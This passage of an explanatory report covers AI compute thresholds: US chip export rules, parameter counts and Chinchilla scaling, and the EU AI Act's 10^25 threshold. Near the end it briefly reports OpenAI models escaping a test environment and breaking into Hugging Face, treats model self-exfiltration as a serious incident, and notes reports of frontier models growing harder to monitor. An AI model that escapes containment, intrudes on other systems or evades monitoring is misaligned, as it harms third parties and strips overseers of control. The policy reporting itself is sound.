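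To stop companies from replacing one powerful chip with several smaller ones, the bureau also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is 15,800 / 814 ≈ 19.4.

A chip intended for data centres now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. Suppose a manufacturer cut the H100 design into quarters and sold each as a separate chip. Each quarter would have a TPP of about 3,950, below 4,800, but it would still need a licence because its density would remain 19.4.

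Exporters had to notify the government before shipping a band of weaker chips to China, and the government could then demand a licence. The band covered chips with a TPP of 2,400–4,800 and a density of 1.6–5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of 3.2–5.92.

The density limit partly addressed clustering. Chinese companies could still link any number of weak chips, but they would need a larger area of silicon to do the same amount of arithmetic, which generally costs more and uses more electricity.

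### The H20 and memory bandwidth

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, both just low enough to keep it out of the band of weaker chips. The H20 had the same area as the H100 but only 15% of its arithmetic speed, so a company would need nearly seven H20s to match the speed of one H100.

In other ways the H20 matched or beat the H100. It had the full 900-gigabyte-per-second link, because the 2023 rule had removed the limit on links. Neither TPP nor density accounts for memory, and the H20's was larger than the H100's (96 gigabytes against 80) and about 19% faster.

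Memory speed matters most for inference. To produce one token of an answer, a chip has to read all the model's parameters from memory. A dense model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes a second and the H100 3,350, so for one user at a time, the H20 would produce up to 4,000 / 70 ≈ 57 tokens a second and the H100 up to 3,350 / 70 ≈ 48.

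The arithmetic hardly slows either chip in this example. Each token takes two operations per parameter, or 140 billion. The H20 can perform 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, enough for about 2,100 tokens.

The H20 loses this advantage when it serves many people at once. A chip can read the parameters once and use them to produce a token for each of several users, so the arithmetic increases while the reading stays the same. In this simple calculation, which ignores the memory that each conversation takes up, the H100 becomes faster somewhere above 40 simultaneous users. The H100 is also faster at processing long prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each read. So the H20 was well suited to part of inference, which became more important as developers began using more compute for each answer.

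In December 2024 the US government restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the type that AI chips use, but it exempted memory already packaged with a processor, so the H20 stayed on sale.

### Changes since 2025

In January 2025, days before President Joe Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere in the world. One exemption introduced a yearly limit on the combined TPP of all the chips a buyer received. Outside the countries of most concern, the limit was 26.9 million per buyer, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That is about 1,700 H100s. An annual total takes account of clusters because many weak chips can reach the limit just as a few strong ones can.

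The new Trump administration never enforced the framework. The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

Policy on the H20 changed repeatedly that year. In April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips and orders it could no longer use. In July the government said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200.

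The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the rules in January 2026 for licences to export chips from the United States to China. If a chip's TPP was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes a second, officials would consider each application individually instead of presuming that they should refuse it. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second.

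The rule's second example is AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900. As in 2000, the government had set its limit just above products already on the market. This time, however, it was reopening a market it had closed, and the new TPP limit was more than four times the 2023 limit.

The January rule also limits how many chips can be exported to China. An exporter must certify that its total shipments of a product to China will be no more than half the amount it has shipped to American customers. It must also show that the exports will not delay American orders, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples of the chips. The bureau no longer relies only on a chip's specifications, as it did in 2022.

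Chinese companies could also rent time on chips abroad that belonged to somebody else, though since November 2023 American exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even for use in another country. The bureau confirmed the licence requirement in guidance of May 2026, which Greenberg Traurig summarise.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is intended to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster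 explains that the total covers data centres that share work over a network.

Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. This rule treats connected machines as one system; the supercomputer rules had not done this for machines on ordinary networks. But it limits only a customer's capacity at any one moment, not how long the customer can use it. Twelve million TPP allows 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a year of continuous use would total about 10^25 operations, the European threshold for training a model.

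The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary found a higher than normal risk that buyers there would pass chips on. Many American-owned buyers are exempt. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also formally removed most of Biden's framework.

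As of December 2026, American companies can apply to sell China chips up to the level of the H200, but officials still refuse anything more powerful by default. Nvidia has stopped these sales, as Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). The company had sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips in the latest quarter, but *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that it left them out of its forecast for the next.

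### Whether the chip limits worked

Critics say the limits failed because Nvidia designed chips to fit them. The best evidence is that between October 2022 and October 2023, Chinese companies could legally buy chips with the same arithmetic speed as the best American ones. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that four of these companies had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. Nvidia's H20 then fell just outside the 2023 limits. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure and said that the company's share of the Chinese market had dropped from 95% to about 50%, which encouraged Chinese rivals. Huang had a commercial interest in saying so, and one would also expect Nvidia to lose sales if the controls were keeping chips out.

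The opposing argument is that a chip designed to fit a limit is still worse. For the A800 and H800, the loss was fairly small. DeepSeek, which trained a leading model on H800s, set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing cores, or about 15%, to manage communication. Developers using H100s also have to use some capacity for this.

The H20 was a much bigger step down. A company training a model on H20s would have to buy, power and connect nearly seven times as many chips to match the arithmetic speed of H100s. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's main difficulty was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Liang had less reason than Huang to exaggerate, since a company looking for talent and customers gains little by saying it is short of chips.

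The effect of the November 2026 rule is harder to judge so soon. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that AI cloud companies have had $12.58 billion of business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. This suggests that Chinese customers had been renting a lot of computing abroad, and that the earlier limits on chip sales had allowed this. The estimate does not measure how much computing they have lost, because they may find it elsewhere. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train models at home and run them overseas.

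The two arguments mostly concern different periods and different uses. The 2022 limits did little to slow Chinese developers, mainly because Nvidia could meet them by changing a feature that mattered less than arithmetic speed. The 2023 limits made training considerably more expensive for anyone who relied on legal purchases, though smuggling reduced this effect. The 2023 limits restricted inference much less because the bureau had left memory bandwidth out of the measure.

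## Parameter counts as a measure of AI models

For about two years after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, people compared language models mainly by their number of parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion. Other companies followed with Jurassic-1 at 178 billion, Gopher at 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG at 530 billion. The number was exact, easy to quote and known to developers before training began. It was also a fair proxy for training compute, because developers trained all four models on nearly the same amount of text, 270–300 billion tokens. Training compute is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so it is proportional to parameters when the number of tokens is fixed.

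Developers had a technical reason to use extra compute mainly to make models larger. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

### Chinchilla and Gopher

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested this advice. They trained more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and tokens.

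In the simplest of their three methods, they trained models of different sizes at each of nine compute budgets. Within a budget, larger models were trained on fewer tokens, and the loss was lowest at an intermediate size. The best size and the best number of tokens each grew roughly with the square root of the budget. The second method, which took the lowest loss at each level of compute from a large set of training runs, gave almost the same result.

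For the third method they fitted a formula to the results:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text can't be predicted with certainty. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too few training tokens. Adding parameters shrinks only the second term, and by less each time. If a developer keeps enlarging the model but holds the tokens at 300 billion, the second term approaches zero while the third stays the same.

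*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* attributes its disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step adjusts the parameters. Developers normally lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models and estimated the results of some shorter runs from losses partway through longer ones. This made short runs look worse than they would have with schedules matched to their length. Most of their models were also much smaller than those in the later paper.

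DeepMind then trained a model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as its own Gopher but a quarter of the parameters. The last column of the table gives scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 60.0% |
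| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 67.6% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four. On BIG-bench, another collection of tests, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, which had more than seven times as many parameters, on three of the four common-sense tests that had results for both.

DeepMind also changed a few other things, including the procedure for adjusting the parameters, so the extra text may not explain the whole improvement. It also compared only this one pair of models at full size. But DeepMind had predicted the result from the 400 smaller runs, which makes a coincidence unlikely.

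*Agentic Large Language Models* gives the usual rule of thumb, which is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind projected that a model of Gopher's size would need 5.9 trillion tokens and 17 times Gopher's compute to make good use of its parameters.

### Why small models now get more data

Chinchilla's rule gives the best model for a fixed amount of training compute. It leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which is about two operations per parameter for every token.

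Suppose a developer could get the same quality from 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens or from 35 billion trained on 4 trillion. The smaller model takes more compute to train:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

6 × (35 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

But it saves 70 billion operations per token it processes for users, so it makes up for the extra training computation after about 3.6 trillion tokens. A hundred million users averaging 1,000 tokens a day would use that many in 36 days. It therefore makes sense to train a popular model on far more data than the rule recommends. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

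Alibaba went further in 2025 with Qwen3-1.7B, an open model (one that anyone can download) with 1.7 billion parameters. Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens and reported an MMLU score of about 63%, slightly above Gopher's 60%, although Gopher has 165 times as many parameters. The two models are much closer in training compute, at about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 × 10^23 for Gopher. Some of Qwen3-1.7B's score may come from better data and methods, or from test questions in its training text. Still, most of what the parameter count missed here was extra training, which a measure of compute would have included.

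### Total and active parameters

Since Chinchilla, the parameter count has also become ambiguous. In each layer of an ordinary language model, every token passes through a large block of parameters called a feed-forward network. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains how a mixture-of-experts model replaces many of these blocks with sets of alternatives, called experts, and uses only a few experts for each token. A small component called a router learns during training which experts to send each token to. The developer can then add parameters without adding much arithmetic.

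In December 2024 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Its router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, and some shared parts of the model process every token. Altogether, about 37 billion parameters, or one-eighteenth of the model, are active for any one token, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025).

Total and active parameter counts are both defensible measures of size. The inactive parameters still matter, since an expert not used for one token may be used for the next. But whether DeepSeek-V3 is a large model or a small one depends on which count is used. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters on every token. DeepSeek-V3 has 1.7 times as many parameters in total but one-eleventh as many active ones, and before post-training it did better on most of the benchmarks.

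For estimating compute, the active count is the right one. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) gives the training data as 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Counting all 671 billion parameters would instead give 6.0 × 10^25 operations. That is six times the European threshold of 10^25, while the first figure is a third of it. DeepSeek's reported chip time of 2.788 million hours on H800s rules out the higher figure, because each chip would have needed to perform about 5,900 trillion operations a second, three times its maximum speed even with 8-bit numbers.

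A developer can also redesign the experts without changing the total or active parameter count. Suppose a layer has 16 experts and each token uses two, which allows 120 different pairs. If the developer splits every expert into four, each token can use eight of the 64 smaller experts. Both counts stay the same, but the number of possible combinations rises to about 4.4 billion. DeepSeek's models use this method.

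Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, now compares open models by both total and active parameters. It reports that MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, a small Chinese model, scored 11 on the company's index of general ability, while Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B scored 6 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The Chinese model has half as many total parameters as Meta's and less than a tenth as many active parameters.

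### What a parameter count still tells an observer

A model's total parameter count determines how much memory it needs. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, so just holding it requires at least nine H100 chips. The amount of arithmetic depends on how many parameters are active for each token. DeepSeek-V3 performs about 74 billion operations per token, compared with 810 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, so it is harder to store than the Llama model but much cheaper to run for many users at once.

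Memory also affects who can use a model. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) describes running a 27-billion-parameter open model from Alibaba on a laptop. The parameters would take up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but a version compressed to about five bits each takes up 17 gigabytes. A government that monitors data centres would not see anyone using a model this way.

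Size is a poor guide to how good such a model is. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives the model a score of 52 on an earlier version of the same index, against a median of 9 for comparable models. In Alibaba's own tests, the model outperformed Qwen 3.7-Plus, which had been among the company's strongest models of any size three months earlier.

A parameter count is also an incomplete guide to how much compute a model uses, because it indicates the compute per token but not the number of tokens in an answer. When asked to draw a pelican on a bicycle, Qwen3.8 27B spent 21 minutes and more than 22,000 tokens on reasoning before it produced about 3,000 tokens of drawing instructions. Across the index, it used nearly four times as many tokens as the median model.

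### Why companies stopped publishing the number

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the parameter count, citing competition and safety. Anthropic and Google do not publish parameter counts for their leading models either, and Artificial Analysis charts size only for open models.

Companies have fairly clear commercial reasons to withhold parameter counts. A rival who knows a model's active parameter count can estimate what each answer costs to produce, and so how much profit the company makes at a given price. The number has also lost much of its value as advertising, since a company with a small, efficient model might wrongly appear to be behind.

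Developers of open models cannot keep the total secret, because anyone who downloads the file can count the parameters. Some advertise it. In *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, Chang (2026) describes Chinese developers' progress by total parameter count. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that the French company Mistral gave both counts for its Large 4 model, one trillion in total and 49 billion active.

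Published parameter counts mostly describe models somewhat behind the best. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, was the largest open model up to that point, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that it ranked third on Artificial Analysis's tests, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI whose sizes are not public.

### Parameter counts in law

The EU's AI Act uses parameter counts in two places. The first is Recital 98, which concerns which models are general-purpose. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help people interpret a law but do not create duties. Recital 98 suggests that a model should count as having "significant generality" if it has at least a billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data through self-supervision, that is, by predicting parts of the data.

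In practice the European Commission starts from its threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which it applies to models that can produce text, speech, images or video. Its *General FAQ* describes this amount of compute as typical for training a one-billion-parameter model on large datasets. By the six-times rule, using that much compute on a model of that size would take about 17 trillion tokens, more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Under Chinchilla's rule, the model would be trained on only about 20 billion tokens, which would take about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, some 800 times less than the threshold.

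The two tests therefore agree only for small models with very large amounts of training. A model with five billion parameters and one trillion training tokens would easily pass the recital's mark, but its 3 × 10^22 FLOP would fall well short of the Commission's. The compute test seems better here because it at least reflects how much data a model was trained on, though it will exclude some capable models that the recital would have included.

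The second place is Annex XIII, which lists what the Commission must consider when it decides whether a model below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP is as capable or influential as those above it. The number of parameters comes first, ahead of the training data and compute, as Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* shows. The annex sets no minimum. It also does not specify whether to count total or active parameters, but this matters less than it would for a fixed limit, because the Commission can consider both.

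China has proposed a fixed limit. In October 2026 its government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some large models. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in a Chinese magazine, the core technology of a model would come under restriction if the model met any one of three conditions:

- at least 10^26 FLOP of compute;
- at least two trillion parameters;
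- a place among the ten most capable models in the world.

A developer would need a licence to transfer restricted technology abroad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreign customers could still use the models over the internet. The government chose numerical limits to give companies a clear, uniform standard, according to 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a Chinese commentary on the draft. A parameter count suits an export rule in one respect, because companies often export the parameter file itself, and an official with access to the file could check the count.

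The magazine's examples use total parameters. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than two trillion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 1.6 trillion, is below the limit but among the top ten, so the ranking would cover a strong model that the parameter count excludes. Covering it would have little effect, because DeepSeek has already published the model and the draft exempts technology that is already public. ERNIE 5.0 is closed and would not qualify for that exemption.

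## The European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations

The EU's AI Act relies mainly on compute, with parameter counts playing a minor part. Officials presume that a model above the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, that comes specifically from the most capable models. The lower threshold of 10^23 appears in the Commission's 2025 guidelines. These are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission follows them when it enforces the Act.

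### The two thresholds

The European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The draft guidelines had suggested 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the figure because the models it had found below 10^23 came from universities and non-profit groups, which it did not think the Act should cover. It allows exceptions in both directions, so an unusually versatile model below 10^23 still counts as general-purpose.

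The developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free open-source models do not have to document them, unless the models pose systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

The legal test for this stricter group is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, passing 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that a model has them. The Commission explained in 2024 that the figure was meant to capture the most advanced models, which then came from a handful of companies.

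### Notification, rebuttal and designation

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run begins. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method.

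A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep tracking the model's total training compute. Suppose a company plans a pre-training run of 9 × 10^24 operations and later adds 1.5 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning. This brings the total to 1.05 × 10^25, and the company has to notify the Commission once it knows the model will cross the threshold.

With the notification, the developer can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk despite its compute. The European Commission puts the burden of proof on the developer, who would normally submit benchmark scores, or forecasts of them if the model does not exist yet. The developer cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission believes the underlying risk remains and someone has to keep managing it. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties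 end, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Under Annex XIII, it must consider benchmark results, autonomy and the number of users as well as parameters, data and compute. It presumes that a model has a large reach once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

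The extra duties start at different times under the two routes. A developer whose model crosses 10^25 operations has them from that moment, even if it doesn't report this, and the Commission can fine it for failing to do so. If the Commission instead designates a model, the duties start only on the day it informs the developer of the decision. A dangerous model below the threshold can therefore be on sale for months before the extra duties apply.

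The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, which it adopts itself but which the European Parliament or the member states can block. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The article does not specify whether the threshold should go up or down.

### What counts as training compute

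The Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation. The European Commission interprets this to mean that developers should, as a general rule, include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. It also treats everything a developer does after the start of the main pre-training run as part of the same model, so the developer cannot split training into stages and treat each as a separate model below 10^25.

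| Included | Left out |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other training that adjusts the model's parameters | Tests of the model, including safety tests |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training earlier models whose parameters go into the new one | Training a separate "parent" model whose outputs the new one learns from |
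| | Training helper models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning |
| | Research and failed experiments that only taught the staff something |

Synthetic data can make the difference for a model near the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (12 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Some of those tokens came from a larger model with 300 billion parameters, which generated 5 trillion tokens so that the developer could pick the best tenth. At two operations per parameter for each token, that took:

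2 × (300 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 3 × 10^24 FLOP

All 5 trillion tokens count because the developer needed them to find the good ones. The total is therefore 1.02 × 10^25 operations, which puts the model above the threshold. If the developer published the data, the total for the same model would fall back to 7.2 × 10^24. The higher total is also only 2% above the threshold, well within the 30% error the Commission tolerates, so two honest developers could disagree about whether the model exceeds it.

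Unlike the American chip limits, the European count doesn't depend on numerical precision. An 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one, so a developer who switches to lower precision saves time and money but doesn't lower the total.

Heim and Koessler disagree with the decision to include post-training compute. They argue that scaling laws describe only pre-training compute, that fine-tuning adds little to the total, and that measuring the total again after every round is impractical. They put fine-tuning at about 1% of pre-training compute in most cases and 14% in the largest they knew of, though developers have since used more compute for post-training, which weakens their second argument. They also cite estimates that post-training improvements can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. On those figures, including post-training compute hardly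 helps, because a method that adds 1% to the total can make a model perform as if its developer had used several times as much.

### When someone else modifies a model

Many companies take another developer's model and train it further. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model, with duties of its own, only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, it asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so a third would be about 1.3 × 10^25, which is above the systemic-risk threshold.

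If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. The Commission chose a proportion because a given amount of extra training data takes more compute on a larger model.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications now use a third of the original model's training compute, and it describes the rule as mainly for the future. If the estimates that Heim and Koessler cite are even roughly right, a modifier can greatly improve a model with far less compute. Because the one-third test is only indicative, officials could still hold that modifier responsible, but they would first have to notice the change.

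The rules also seem to leave a gap just below 10^25. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and a second company trains it further with 2 × 10^24. The resulting model has taken 1.1 × 10^25 operations. But the first company never crossed the threshold and the second used less than a third of the original compute, so neither has to notify anyone under the rough test.

### Whether compute is good enough as a first filter

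Sara Hooker, who led the research lab at the Canadian AI company Cohere, argued in a July 2024 essay that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy briefing that draws on the essay, contrasts compute thresholds with the birth weight below which doctors consider a baby at risk. Researchers have established a clear link between low birth weight and harm, but Cohere argues that the link is much looser for compute, because cleaner data, fine-tuning and new architectures can all improve a model without much extra compute, and because risk also depends on how people use the model.

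Cohere notes, for example, that Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a model with more than 20 times as many parameters. This compares size rather than compute, and Meta had trained its small model on an unusually large amount of text. Cohere also thought that no existing model was likely to meet the thresholds. It was wrong about the European one, since the research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 passed 10^25 operations in March 2023. Cohere sells its own models and would be affected by the rules, but the 41-fold differences that Mertens and colleagues found within single companies suggest that its general point about efficiency has held up well.

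Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged what the thresholds are for, since a first filter doesn't have to measure risk accurately. They would also allow some precautionary safeguards above the threshold, as long as the developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary. They thought the EU AI Act mostly followed this approach.

The Act does follow it in allowing rebuttals and in basing most safeguards on an assessment of the particular model. But the Act uses the threshold as more than a first filter, because crossing 10^25 operations immediately brings duties on security and incident reporting, which continue while the Commission considers a rebuttal. This seems defensible for a company that can afford a 10^25 run, though it means that if the presumption is wrong, the developer has to do more than some paperwork.

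The EU has also done part of what Cohere recommended. Cohere asked for thresholds that can change, which the Act provides for, and for clearer rules on counting operations, which the guidelines supply.

Hooker's objection is strongest for models below 10^25, because the filter never selects them for closer examination. The lower threshold helps a little, because the Commission can request the documentation of any general-purpose model and may find one worth designating. But developers of open-source models below 10^25 don't have to produce that documentation, and anyone can download and modify these models. Officials would therefore have to rely on public information and their own tests for some of the models that are hardest to control after release.

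### How many models cross the threshold

By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 operations, according to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026). Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10^26 in February 2025. Epoch expects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (August 2026). The number above 10^25 will be larger, because it also includes models between 10^25 and 10^26.

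One alternative is a relative threshold, set at a fraction of the largest training run so far. At one tenth, the threshold would have been just over 10^25 operations when Grok 3 passed 10^26. Compute for frontier models has been doubling about every six months, or growing tenfold about every 20 months, so on that trend the threshold would have passed 10^26 by the end of 2026. The number of models covered would depend on how closely other developers followed the leader, not on the price of computing.

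The drawback is that a model could stop being covered by the rules without becoming any safer, a problem the American limits on supercomputer exports also had in 2002. One company's very large training run could immediately free several competitors from their duties. Leading companies also do not usually publish how much compute they use, so other developers would depend on the regulator to tell them where the threshold was.

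The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a government body define frontier models by their capabilities and update the definition regularly. It points out that European law already has a moving standard, because "high-impact capabilities" depend on what the most advanced models can do. The European Commission has confirmed that it does not treat the level of these capabilities as fixed. When considering a rebuttal, it looks at whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification and how far its compute exceeds 10^25 operations.

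In principle, a developer that notifies the Commission in late 2026 of a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations has a fair chance of avoiding the extra duties, since the leading models will probably be far ahead of it. This works like a relative threshold, except that each developer has to make its own case and officials have to read it, which would be a lot of work with 200 models.

### What has happened so far

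Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. But it is unclear how many models developers have notified the Commission about, whether it has designated any below the threshold, and whether it has accepted any rebuttals.

The transition rules are one reason to expect that fewer models are fully regulated than the 33 Epoch counted. All 33 date from before August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to make any that were already on the European market comply. For newer models, the duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the European Commission could enforce them. The Commission reports holding technical discussions with developers during that year and having most of the relevant companies sign its code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance.

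Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and order a recall. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mätzler adds that developers whose models posed systemic risk received extra questions, so the Commission evidently had its own view of which developers these were. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, but dates them to 1 September.

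The first serious test of the rules came in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident had little to do with compute. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to the Chinese news outlet Yicai. In September a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

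It is uncertain whether the Act covers such an escape, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises. According to a New York Times investigation summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. But the Commission's guidelines define a model's lifecycle as beginning at pre-training, and they treat a model copying itself out of the developer's systems as a serious incident. Given this uncertainty, a developer could notify the Commission of a model trained with far more than 10^25 operations and still argue that the rules did not apply when it did damage.

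The Commission was still collecting information in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and the New York Times put the Commission's AI safety unit at about 40 in September. In an open letter that Uuk also describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims,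 including claims about compute. Without that capacity, officials would find it hard to tell whether a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 operations used 1.2 × 10^25.

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI amended the AI Act in 2026. It delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in recruitment, but left the 10^25 threshold unchanged. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has published six reports relevant to regulating general-purpose models, including how to categorise them, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*. The Commission could draw on this work for a delegated act, but the threshold was still 10^25 in October 2026, when Rijo described the rules.

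## The American threshold of 10^26 operations and the Hugging Face incident

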